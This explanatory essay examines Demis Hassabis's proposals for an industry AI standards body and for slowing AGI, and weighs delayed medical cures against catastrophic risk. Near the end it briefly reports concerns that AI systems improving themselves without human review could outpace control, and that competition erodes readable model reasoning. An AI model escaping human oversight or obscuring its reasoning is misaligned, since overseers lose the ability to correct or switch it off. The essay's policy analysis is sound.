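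On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They provisionally called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so it might be ready by the date Hassabis wanted.

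The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in late September was weaker than the one Hassabis had proposed. It would set rules for testing models before release and reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself, and they did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

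The loss of federal oversight matters most because a private group cannot bar a model that fails its tests from the American market. The step from voluntary to mandatory, which Bengio already thought too vague, would therefore need a new government decision. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may also face problems under competition law, which makes a slowdown harder to arrange without official backing.

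On 29 September, Google and five other companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that Trump described it as "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely. The two companies that had opposed the executive order joined the accord, but it left the companies to police themselves.

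### Can the industry pay for its own watchdog?

FINRA's own record is a reason for doubt. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the brokerage firms that fund it more than the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. Kahn also reports that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had the power to apply that label to high-risk firms, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

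Very few companies build frontier AI models, which creates a further problem. If three of them pay for the organisation and supply much of its expertise, its staff will find it hard to fail a model that one of the three has spent billions on. The companies may also find strict rules convenient, because they already have the lawyers and security teams to comply and a start-up doesn't.

Hassabis anticipated part of this. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board, and suggested winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He also argued that testing needs a lot of computing power and well-paid specialists, and that industry would have to provide most of the money. Secret tests and outside auditors would help too. An independent board is a safeguard if the companies cannot choose or remove its members, but he did not say who would appoint them. Under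 his original plan, the government could at least have stepped in if the board became too lenient.

Kahn concludes that FINRA may not be the best model but might be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will allow. That seems right, and it is a decent argument for starting with that model, but it gives little reason to rely on the result to slow anyone down.

The plan has a better answer to the worry that other countries won't join. If the tests became mandatory, a Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to pass them too. Other governments might accept the results, as many already rely on American decisions about medicines. So the Standards Body could gain influence abroad without a treaty. But it would have no power over a model that a government built for its own military and did not intend to sell.

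### Google in the race

Critics also point out that Hassabis regrets a race that his own company helps lead. On 21 July, a week after the essay, Google released three new Gemini models. Its flagship model was late that summer, but Bloomberg reported that poor results on coding benchmarks caused the delay, so Google was probably not holding the model back on principle.

Critics were making this complaint before the essay was published. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to be open about how it tests its frontier models for safety. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later. That June, dozens of people from the campaign group PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's London office. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise, Time magazine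 reported. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

Hassabis answers the general charge by saying that DeepMind is one of several developers. If it stopped alone, he argues, the others would carry on and the world would lose a developer that takes the risks seriously. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, because rivals were close behind and his essay probably got the attention it did because he ran one of the companies its proposals would bind.

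It doesn't excuse a late safety report, because Google could have published one on time whatever its competitors did. The same goes for giving outsiders access. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and neither made this depend on China. The fairest test of Hassabis's sincerity is what Google does when acting alone would put it at little disadvantage, and Google did badly on that test with Gemini 2.5.

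Better evidence in his favour comes from before the present race. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got it to promise an ethics board, although Google never disclosed who sat on it. They then spent years seeking more independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had sought a separate legal structure, like those some non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing. Two years later it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put the combined group to work on Gemini.

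Hassabis was asking for outside control of AGI long before the idea was popular, and his employer turned him down. That makes his proposals harder to dismiss as public relations. It also suggests that his views are a limited guide to what Google will accept, especially since he gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind in August 2026.

His colleagues have continued to make this argument since then. In September, DeepMind opened an institute to study the effects of AGI, which Hassabis leads with his co-founder Shane Legg and the Google executive James Manyika. Legg said that capabilities must not advance faster than safety and that Amodei's plan was worth considering, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). In one of the institute's first essays, DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticised how quickly OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. They warned that competition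 weakens companies' incentive to keep a model's reasoning readable, and said that regulation could help. They also thought that companies could keep building more capable models if they designed them from the start to have readable reasoning.

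## Would that slower path delay the cures?

Hassabis has suggested that a slower path might have brought cures sooner. But he has planned since 2010 to build AGI and then use it to solve everything else, which implies that a later AGI means later cures for at least some diseases. The harm to patients from a delay depends mostly on how much better the delayed models would be at medicine than the tools researchers could still use.

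### "Left it in the lab"

Hassabis linked going slower to curing disease in a Guardian interview in the summer of 2025. He said of AI that, if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer", done more work like AlphaFold and "maybe cured cancer or something like that" (reposted by Fanatical Futurist, 2025). Crouse (2025) reported the same interview for the prediction in the article's headline, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*.

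In April 2026 the video journalist Cleo Abram read the line back to Hassabis in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, and asked what the world had gained and lost since ChatGPT drew Google into a race over consumer products. In his reply, which the transcript site Versolexis published in full, he said he would have preferred a CERN-like effort for the last stages of AGI. It might have taken "maybe a decade or even two decades longer", he said, but in the meantime researchers could have built "many types of AlphaFolds and Isomorphics", which would have given the public cures, new materials and new energy sources.

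The idea is that the race takes up people who could be working on medicine, which is plausible. AlphaFold 2 needed little computing power, but it did need a small team of unusually good researchers, and AI companies now compete hard for such people. The race also took up Hassabis's own time when he took charge of all of Google's AI, including its chatbots.

"Cured cancer" is much harder to believe. Abram told Hassabis she had struggled to find an available drug whose development AlphaFold had sped up. He instead cited the nuclear pore complex, a huge protein ring that lets molecules in and out of the cell nucleus. Researchers worked out its structure with AlphaFold's help, but he conceded that this was more of a basic biology result. He hopes to see dozens of drugs that AlphaFold partly helped develop "in a few years' time". A few more systems like AlphaFold in 2021 would probably have led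 to more discoveries like the nuclear pore's structure, and the drugs that followed would still be in trials.

The remark is also about how AI could have developed in the past. A slowdown that began now would not move anyone from working on chatbots to cancer research unless someone funded the switch.

Hassabis also sees advantages in the path the world took. Progress is faster, the public can try models only three to six months behind those in the labs, and millions of users find faults that in-house testers miss. Of these advantages, faster progress matters most for patients.

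### AGI before the cures

Hassabis told Abram that he had always thought of AI as "potentially the ultimate tool" for advancing science and medicine. That alone does not make AGI necessary, since AlphaFold is AI but not AGI. But in the Versolexis transcript, he goes further and imagines a world 50 years from now in which people have built AGI safely, used it on "root node problems" (those whose solutions open up a whole branch of research), and cured "all these terrible diseases". If he is right that AGI would do much of this work, a later AGI would mean that some people die waiting for it.

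His recent AGI forecasts create a second difficulty. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that AGI would arrive within two to three years. At the start of the year he had said three to five years. He also argued that the best way to win the public over to advanced AI was to cure major diseases with it.

That plan depends on the cures coming before AGI. If AGI arrives by autumn 2029, an Isomorphic drug that volunteers first took in January 2027 would, at the average pace, have only just finished phase 1. On his own forecast, AGI will arrive before the medicines that are supposed to reassure people about it. Delaying AGI is close to the only way to have the cures come first, as he wants.

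### The case against waiting

Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if advanced AI would end cancer, a two-year pause would mean about 20 million more deaths, and the one or two decades that Hassabis mentioned would mean 100 to 200 million. If AI would also end heart disease, dementia and infections, the deaths from each year of delay would approach the roughly 60 million a year from all causes. Many of the people who would die are already ill, while the catastrophe that a pause is meant to prevent may never happen. Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to count these deaths, just as a drug regulator should count the patients who die while it reviews a good drug.

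Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives reasons to take the premise seriously. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI "will help us cure cancer" and may help to eradicate tropical diseases, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. In a 2024 essay he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. If so, at any point during that boom, a one-year delay would leave doctors nearly a decade behind where they could have been. Yet at Davos he immediately went on to warn of "immense and grave risks", and by September he was asking companies to slow down, so he evidently doesn't consider his forecast a decisive argument against doing so.

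The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, in this case ordinary ageing. In his simplest model, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, but would live about 1,400 years if superintelligent medicine permanently gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building superintelligence would therefore raise their expected lifespan unless the chance that it killed everyone was above about 97 per cent.

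That result counts only people already alive and leaves out the generations that extinction would prevent. It also compares building superintelligence with never building it, an option Hassabis has never proposed. He wants to build AGI later and more carefully, so the useful comparison is between earlier and later dates.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that governments pause frontier development for *p* years, but researchers keep AlphaFold, IsoDDE and every general model already on the market. Suppose also that the paused models would have designed a drug for some disease *s* years faster than those tools can.

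The researchers can start right away with the tools they have and finish *s* years later than they would have without the pause, or they can wait *p* years for the better models. They will choose whichever is quicker, so the pause delays the drug by at most the smaller of *p* and *s*. If they can't find a drug without the paused models, the delay is *p*.

A two-year pause would delay a drug by up to two years if the paused models would have saved three years, but by no more than half a year if they would have saved only half a year. The true delay could be smaller, because a team can start with the old tools and switch when the pause ends. If the design takes four years with the old tools and one with the new, the team would be half done when the pause ended and could finish the rest in six months, so the drug would be a year and a half late.

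The same rule gives very different answers for the different kinds of slowing that people have proposed:

| How much later the models arrive | They would save 3 years | They would save 6 months | Only they could find the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (testing before release) | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2 years | 2 years | 6 months | 2 years |
| 10 years | 3 years | 6 months | 10 years |
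| 20 years | 3 years | 6 months | 20 years |

The delay from the kind of testing that Hassabis's Standards Body would do would cause patients almost no harm. His ideal path would do little harm to patients whose diseases specialised tools can handle and terrible harm to the rest, so it depends on those tools being good enough to leave few diseases out. They might be, if more people worked on them. If that extra work saved more time than the paused models would have, cures would come sooner than without the pause, which is roughly what he suggested to the Guardian.

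The paused models might also shorten trials, perhaps by picking out the patients most likely to respond. If so, the time saved in trials has to be added to *s*. If the models would save half a year in design and a year in trials, a two-year pause could delay a drug by up to 18 months instead of six. If they would save three years in design alone, the delay would still be at most two years, because nobody has to wait longer than the pause itself. The extra delay would mainly affect drugs that were in trials during the pause or about to enter them, since later drugs would get the shorter trials anyway.

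### Do slow trials make the delay harmless?

A delay in designing a drug would still delay the cure, even though trials, not computers, hold medicine back, as people who favour slowing down often point out. Trials come after design, so if a drug enters ten years of trials two years late, it reaches patients two years late. The length of trials therefore supports the case for slowing down less than these people tend to think.

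Slow trials do support their case if the world runs short of trial sites or suitable patients. Extra drug candidates would then have to wait, and a pause would mostly shorten the queue. Their case is also stronger if researchers need ten years of patient records to learn what causes an illness, because a more capable model may not get them the answer any sooner.

Hassabis made a related point in November 2026, in a conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman on the podcast Masters of Scale. According to 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), he said that mathematics, code and games have fairly clear ways to check an answer, so AI systems can improve by practising against themselves and learning from the results. Medicine has few such checks. An AI system that improved itself would therefore probably make progress in mathematics and programming well before medicine, and giving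 up the first year or two of that progress might do patients fairly little harm.

But most drugs fail, often because researchers chose the wrong target. At the average pace, a drug that fails at the end of phase 2 has been in trials for almost six years. If a model helped researchers understand a disease well enough to avoid one such failure, it would save more time than the two-year pause in the example, and the pause would then delay treatment by the full two years. Nobody knows yet whether frontier models can do this. The delay is probably small for me-too drugs against familiar targets, but for Alzheimer's it could easily be as long as the pause.

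### Could medical AI carry on without the race?

Governments could try to slow frontier models and leave specialised scientific AI alone. A protein model would probably fall below the Standards Body's threshold anyway.

A lot of medical work could continue under such an exemption. Hassabis told Abram that Isomorphic's software can check within hours how a candidate drug would bind to the 20,000 or so other proteins in the human body. In Fortune (2026) he said moving drug discovery from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient".

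DeepMind also has a specialised system, AlphaGenome, that analyses a long stretch of DNA and predicts whether changing a single letter would do harm, even in the 98 per cent of the genome that does not code for proteins. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, asked Hassabis through Abram how soon AI could reliably find the exact change behind a patient's illness, which CRISPR could then in principle correct. He said AlphaGenome was probably not good enough yet, and that diseases involving many mutations at once were harder still.

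An exemption would need its own limits, because a model that can design a medicine may also help someone design a toxin. Specialised and general systems are also getting harder to tell apart. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, runs on Gemini and proposes hypotheses for researchers to test. It suggested existing drugs that might work against a type of leukaemia, and some stopped leukaemia cells from growing in the laboratory. In the Versolexis transcript, Hassabis says he expects a good deal from combining general models like Gemini with the search methods DeepMind developed for Go. A pause would stop those general models from improving.

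AlphaFold 2 uses transformers, a design from general AI research. Google researchers published it in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so it didn't come from the commercial race. Outsiders can't tell how much Isomorphic's private engine relies on Gemini.

Computing power is more of a problem. In April 2026, Hassabis told the investor Harry Stebbings that it was the main bottleneck in AI, including for experiments with new ideas, according to another Versolexis transcript. The race has led companies to build enormous data centres that biologists can also use, but they have to compete with chatbots for the chips. A pause in training the largest models might free some chips for science. If it also scared off investors, companies would build fewer data centres, and after a few years biologists might be no better off.

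A slowdown could also affect funding. Google paid for AlphaFold out of its advertising profits before the current AI race began, so DeepMind's best-known scientific work depended more on a rich, patient owner than on competition. Isomorphic has raised its money during the boom, and Thrive Capital, which led its 2025 funding round, is also a large investor in OpenAI. Some of that money surely came from investors' excitement about AI in general. But Isomorphic's biggest round closed during a sell-off, so a short slowdown would probably do little harm to its work. A ten-year slowdown would do more, because Isomorphic's tools would miss out on advances that general AI research would otherwise have made.

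### If the danger is real

A catastrophe would also prevent the cures. According to 新浪网's summary of his conversation with Hoffman, Hassabis worried that AI systems improving themselves without human review could develop too fast for anyone to control and become a kind of intelligence that people do not understand. He wanted developers to focus for now on tools that people can correct and switch off.

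Many others share his view. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported in September that AI pioneers and executives had warned of an "intelligence explosion". On 1 December Hassabis shared a statement in which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI might be close to improving itself with little or no human instruction and that humans must stay in control. 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026) reported Hassabis's comment that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were essential to manage the risks and get the benefits.

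If, as Bostrom assumes, superintelligence would end disease and ageing altogether, about 60 million people would die during a year's delay who could otherwise have lived, or roughly three-quarters of 1 per cent of the eight billion now alive. Even if only people now alive count, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. For someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent, removing a tenth of it would be more than enough. If AI would cure only cancer, a reduction of about an eighth of a percentage point would justify the delay.

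Those thresholds are low, but a delay would not automatically meet them. A year's delay might easily do so if researchers used it to learn how to check what a model is really doing. But if one country stopped while another carried on, the delay might not lower the risk at all, in which case patients would have waited for nothing. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In many of his models, the best plan is to move quickly until AGI is within reach, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

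Like Bostrom, Hassabis would slow down only in the last stages of building AGI, but he would take a decade or two over them rather than pause briefly. Hassabis told Abram that those stages had already begun.
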